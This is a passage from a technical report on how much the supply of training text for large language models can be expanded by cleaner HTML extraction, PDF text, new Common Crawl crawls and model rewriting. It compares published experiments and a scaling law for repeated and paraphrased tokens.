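The share of the gain that frontier developers have taken can't be calculated from public evidence, but that evidence does limit how much a secret filter could help. A private filter that matched the best published selection would beat DCLM-Baseline's classifier by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6 on general tests in small runs, and probably by less in a run of tens of trillions of tokens. A much larger advantage would require a ranking far better than any published one, and nothing disclosed so far suggests that one exists.

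## Do better extraction, new crawls and rewriting raise the ceiling?

The estimates so far compare selections from one fixed body of text. Developers can also change that text by extracting it more cleanly, crawling more pages, or having a language model rewrite it. Cleaner extraction has saved about as much computation as a good quality filter, although most newer datasets already benefit from it. New crawls add only a few percent a year. Rewriting has produced large savings in small runs, but those savings don't count toward the ceiling on filtering.

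### Cleaner text from the same pages

A crawler saves a web page as HTML, the code that a browser turns into the visible page. A program called an extractor then has to separate the article from the menus, cookie notices and lists of links that usually surround it. Common Crawl publishes ready-made text files, but they keep much of this clutter. Dataset builders can instead run an extractor such as Resiliparse, Trafilatura or jusText on the HTML.

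Li and colleagues extracted text in three ways, applied the RefinedWeb rules to each version, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the results. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports a similar comparison on different benchmarks, so only the gaps within each column are comparable.

| Source of the text | CORE, Li and colleagues | Average score, *Blu-WERP* |
|---|---|---|
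| Common Crawl's own text files | 20.7 | 40.6 |
| Resiliparse | 24.1 | 44.0 |
| Trafilatura | 24.5 | 44.3 |
| jusText | not tested | 44.7 |

Better extraction gained 3.4 to 3.8 CORE points without adding any pages, more than the 2.7 that DCLM-Baseline's classifier gained at the same scale. At roughly 2 points per doubling of computation, the extraction gain is equivalent to using 3.2 to 3.7 times as much computation. On Li and colleagues' broader 53-task average, extraction gained less, with 1.2 points for Resiliparse and 0.3 for Trafilatura.

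The gain is large because a filter can only keep or drop a whole page. If a good article comes with forty lines of menu text, the filter must keep both or drop both, and a model trained on the page uses computation to predict the menu. Penedo and colleagues also got a better model from Trafilatura's text in a 28-billion-token test with almost no filtering, and they found that Common Crawl's files kept too much menu text.

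Some of the progress of open datasets therefore came from extraction rather than selection. C4, RedPajama and Dolma all used Common Crawl's text files, while RefinedWeb used Trafilatura. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, RefinedWeb beat C4 by 2.7 points, less than extraction alone produced in the smaller runs. Li and colleagues suggest that extraction partly explains this lead, but it could explain all of it.

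DCLM-Pool already contains Resiliparse text, so the baseline for the ceilings calculated earlier includes the better extraction. A developer using Common Crawl's extracted text could gain from both better extraction and selection, but few large projects still use it.

### Different extractors, different pages

The choice among good extractors hardly affects scores on general tests but strongly affects how much text is kept. *FLUX* compares Resiliparse and Trafilatura on the same files from a December 2025 crawl. Resiliparse produced 54.6 billion English tokens and Trafilatura 35.5 billion, but a small model scored higher with Trafilatura's text (0.433 against 0.409). Trafilatura took seven times as long to run.

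In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found a way to get more text without this loss. They ran the same pages through Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, then put each version through the DCLM-Baseline pipeline. Only 39 percent of the pages that survived did so under more than one extractor. The classifier's score for a page probably depends on how much clutter the extractor leaves in. The researchers combined the surviving pages, keeping one version of each, and trained models with about 7 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens.

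| Text | Share the classifier keeps | Tokens available | CORE (version 2) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse only | Top 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| Resiliparse only, looser filter | Top 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| Three extractors | Top 11% of each | 565 billion | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Three extractors, looser filter for two | Top 11%, 15% and 15% | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

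Combining extractors gave 71 percent more text than Resiliparse alone at about the same CORE score. A second round of deduplication cut the increase to 58 percent. Loosening the filter on a single extractor gave nearly as much text but lowered MMLU by 5.5 points, compared with 2.1 for combining extractors. The CORE differences are within the variation between repeated runs, which was 0.7 to 1.0 points for a smaller model.

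If the 58 percent gain held for all of DCLM-Pool, a filter as strict as DCLM-Baseline would yield about 6 trillion tokens instead of 3.8 trillion. The compute a run can use without repeating text grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the largest such run could be 2.5 times as large. The extra text does little to raise the ceiling for small runs, which already have plenty of good text, but it should slow the ceiling's fall as runs grow. In a test with artificially scarce text, the combined dataset helped most when text was scarcest.

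General benchmarks also miss some large differences between extractors. Li, Gardner and colleagues collected pages with data tables and made them a fifth of the training mix. On WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables, models scored 11.9 percent when trained with Resiliparse's version of those pages, 3.7 percent with Trafilatura's and 1.6 percent with jusText's. jusText deletes most tables, and filtering the extracted text can't restore them.

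### Extraction by a language model

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, replaced hand-written extraction rules with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters. The model only labels each existing block of a page as main content or clutter, so it can't invent text. Running it on 300 billion pages would take too much computation, so the team grouped pages that share a template, ran the model on one page per group, and turned its choices into rules for the others. Only 0.4 percent of the pages then need a GPU.

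On the team's own test pages, the new extractor's text scored 0.82 out of 1 for agreement with human annotation, compared with 0.64 for Trafilatura's. The effect on training was much smaller. After identical filtering, models trained on 62 billion tokens averaged 50.8 percent on 13 benchmarks with the new extractor and 49.7 percent with Trafilatura. Most of the gain came on general-knowledge tests. *Dripper* (2025) reports the same scores for models with 1 billion parameters, evidently from the same experiment.

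Further gains from this kind of extraction look limited. In *Dripper*, large commercial models doing the same labelling scored 0.90 to 0.91, only slightly above the small model's 0.88. *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark covering more kinds of page, also shows a narrower lead over Trafilatura, 0.83 against 0.79. The best extractor in that comparison scored 0.86 and recovered about three quarters of the passages it should have kept. It is unclear how much the missing text would help a model, because accuracy against human annotation is a weak predictor of training results.

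### Text in PDF files

Common Crawl also holds PDF files, which builders of web datasets have mostly ignored. They make up only about 0.6 percent of recent crawls, but they are long. For *FinePDFs* (2025), the AI company Hugging Face extracted more than 3 trillion tokens from 1.29 billion files in over a thousand languages. That is nearly as many tokens as DCLM-Baseline has, but only part of FinePDFs is English.

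Many of these PDFs were incomplete because Common Crawl cut off files over 1 megabyte until April 2025. In one crawl from early 2023, 26 percent of PDFs were incomplete, compared with 2 percent of HTML pages. The team tried to download 303 million files again but got only 162 million, because many old links were dead. For scanned documents, it also needed a model that reads images of pages, which processed about five pages a second on an H100 GPU.

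The ceiling on HTML text doesn't cover PDFs, which add to the supply. After building FineWeb and its multilingual successor, the team turned to PDFs because it considered Common Crawl's HTML archives effectively exhausted. Adding a new source this way won't work a second time, because no one has reported another large store of unused documents of this kind in the archive.

### What each new crawl adds

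About 30 percent of the pages in a crawl usually come from addresses that Common Crawl had not visited before. The table covers seven crawls, from Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) through its *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

| Crawl | Pages | Pages from new addresses | Share new | Hosts reached |
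|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.61 billion | 747 million | 29% | 47.0 million |
| February 2026 | 2.10 billion | 626 million | 30% | 45.5 million |
| March 2026 | 1.97 billion | 600 million | 30% | 44.0 million |
| April 2026 | 2.19 billion | 661 million | 30% | 43.2 million |
| May 2026 | 2.16 billion | 668 million | 31% | 41.4 million |
| June 2026 | 2.10 billion | 479 million | 23% | 40.8 million |
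| August 2026 | 2.14 billion | 700 million | 33% | 40.2 million |

Each crawl adds 640 million new addresses on average. If DCLM-Baseline's filter kept its usual 1.6 percent of the text, twelve such crawls a year would add about 150 billion strictly filtered tokens, an increase of 4 percent. The filter might keep a larger share, because new addresses probably hold fewer repeated pages than the pool does.

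The number of hosts (roughly, separate websites) fell in every crawl listed, for a total drop of 14 percent in ten months. Common Crawl's announcements don't give a reason. Publishers blocking its crawler could explain the fall, and so could a change in how it chooses addresses. Rich Skrenta (2026), the foundation's director, mentions in his *Q2 2026 Update* an opt-out registry that the foundation launched in 2025, but he gives no figures for its use.

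Older measurements show that blocking falls mostly on valuable pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) checked the sources of C4 for restrictions in robots.txt, the file that lists which pages crawlers may visit. Within about a year, site owners had fully blocked crawlers from around 5 percent of C4's tokens, but from 28 percent of the tokens in its most actively maintained sources. Older archives still contain these pages, so blocking reduces the supply of new text much more than the existing pool.

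Much of the new text is also machine-written. The marketing firm Graphite (2025) ran a detector over 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and found that machine-written articles overtook human-written ones in late 2024. Detectors make mistakes, and articles are only one kind of page, so the machine-written share of a whole crawl may differ.

A quality filter may not remove machine-written pages. DCLM-Baseline's classifier was trained partly on machine-written answers as examples of good text, so it could even favour such pages. They aren't necessarily bad training text, but they mostly restate what the model that wrote them learned from earlier pages. The 4 percent annual growth in strictly filtered text could therefore overstate the growth in new information.

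### Rewriting pages with a model

A model can also rewrite pages on purpose. Nemotron-CC is the best-known large example, with 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens rewritten. Nvidia used a language model to rephrase low-quality pages into cleaner prose and to turn high-quality pages into questions and answers, condensed versions and lists of facts. Most of the rewritten tokens came from high-quality pages.

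In the Apple team's runs, training on only the rewrites scored 5 points higher than training on only the original pages. On the team's other pool, ten times as many tokens raised the score by 7.3 points, so the 5-point gain is equivalent to roughly five times as many tokens. The best filters save about as much, but part of the gain from rewriting comes from selection, because the source pages for the rewrites were better than average.

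In *Recycling the Web*, Thao Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead rewrote pages that filters discard, mixed them with high-quality original text, and trained models at three of the DCLM benchmark's scales. The average score over 22 tasks rose by 1.0 points at 1 billion parameters, 1.3 at 3 billion and 2.5 at 7 billion. At 7 billion, they judged adding the rewritten text to be as good as doubling the amount of web data.

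DatologyAI reports bigger savings for *BeyondWeb* (2025), in which fairly small models rewrite web pages in many styles and formats. Models trained on this data needed up to 7.7 times fewer tokens to reach the same score than with ordinary open web data, and 2.7 times fewer than with Nemotron-CC's high-quality rewrites. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on BeyondWeb beat one with 8 billion trained on the same number of tokens from Cosmopedia, an earlier synthetic dataset. Using rewriting models larger than about 3 billion parameters brought little extra benefit. As with its earlier curation results, the company is measuring its own product.

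### What is a derived token worth?

These comparisons use runs of a few hundred billion tokens at most, where good text is not scarce. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, ask how far repeated or paraphrased text can replace fresh text when the supply is fixed. They extend the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

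D is the number of fresh tokens, and D′ is the number of derived tokens, which repeat or paraphrase the fresh ones. The token-effectiveness function η gives the value of a derived token as a fraction of a fresh token's value. It is 1 if the two are equally useful and 0 if the derived token is useless.

The value of η falls as a developer adds more derived text. With r = D′/D, the researchers fit

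η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

R* is the most that derived text can ever add, as a multiple of the fresh text. If R* is 2, unlimited repetition of a dataset is worth two extra fresh datasets of the same size. Setting R* to 15.5 for every model gives Muennighoff and colleagues' repetition formula. Qin and colleagues instead let it depend on model size and on fresh tokens per parameter:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

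They fitted the constants to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on up to 30 billion fresh tokens from the training corpus of the open Olmo 3 models. A small language model wrote up to 16 paraphrases of each document, in the form of questions, mathematics, encyclopaedia text, lists of frequently asked questions, or tables. Both exponents were negative, so derived text is worth less when the model is larger or fresh text is more plentiful. The table shows R* at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, calculated from the fitted constants.

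| Model size | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 14 | 35 |
| 100 million | 8 | 7 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Paraphrases help small models more than repeated text does. For a model with 7 billion parameters, paraphrases would add almost nothing, and repetition would add only a tenth of what Muennighoff and colleagues' formula allows. If these results are right, strict filters would run out of useful text much sooner than was assumed in the estimates for large runs.

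The extrapolation is unreliable. When Qin and colleagues fitted the law to their two smallest sizes and predicted the losses of larger models, the typical error was about 8 percent. That is more than the gain from doubling the fresh text of a 600-million-parameter model from 30 billion to 60 billion tokens, which by their constants would lower the loss by only about 5 percent. The law also seems to overestimate the harm from repeating text. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on four passes over the same text, its loss was 0.5 percent higher than with fresh text, whereas the law implies about 2 percent.

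An average such as η can also overstate the value of the later passes in a long run. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), which uses a similar measure, points out that the last pass is worth less than the average. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, a repeated token in a 40-epoch run is worth 37 percent of a fresh token on average, but only 8 percent in the last epoch.

### New information or repetition in another form?

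A rewritten page can contain only information from the original page and the rewriting model. If the new model also trains on the original, and the rewriting model was trained on the same web text, the rewrite adds almost no facts. It can still help, as repetition does, because a model doesn't learn everything from a page in one pass, and new wording may make a fact easier to learn than an identical copy would.

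This would explain why paraphrases help small models most in Qin and colleagues' experiments, but the gains Nguyen and colleagues report in *Recycling the Web* grew with model size. Qin and colleagues paraphrased documents that the model also trained on in their original form, whereas Nguyen and colleagues rewrote pages that a strict filter would have removed. The facts on those pages were new to the model. Recycling discarded pages may therefore recover some of the coverage that a strict filter loses, which paraphrasing the best pages can't do.

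The scaling law also caps η at 1, so a paraphrased token is worth at most one fresh token, while DatologyAI's figures imply that a rewritten token is worth several ordinary ones. Both could be right, because Qin and colleagues' fresh text had already been carefully selected and ordinary web text has not. If so, much of the saving from rewriting is relative to poor text, and a good filter would also provide it.

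Another doubt is that rewriting text as questions and answers may teach models the format of the tests. Qin and colleagues found no sign of this, since loss predicted benchmark scores equally well for original, repeated and paraphrased text. But their models were small, and most of their accuracy tests were reading comprehension or sentence completion rather than exam questions like MMLU's.

Rewriting also uses computation that the multipliers leave out. Generating a token with Qin and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter paraphraser takes about 3.4 billion FLOP, and training a 600-million-parameter model on it takes 3.6 billion, so rewriting nearly doubles the computation per token. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it would add less than 1 percent. Rewriting therefore adds proportionally least to the computation for large models, which would also gain least from it according to Qin and colleagues'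 law.

A direct test would train four models of several billion parameters on the same strictly filtered dataset, in runs long enough to repeat it many times. The first model would fill the extra tokens with repeats, the second with rewrites of the same pages, the third with rewrites of the discarded pages, and the fourth with the discarded pages themselves. If the third did much better than the fourth, rewriting would be adding useful training data that selecting pages can't provide.
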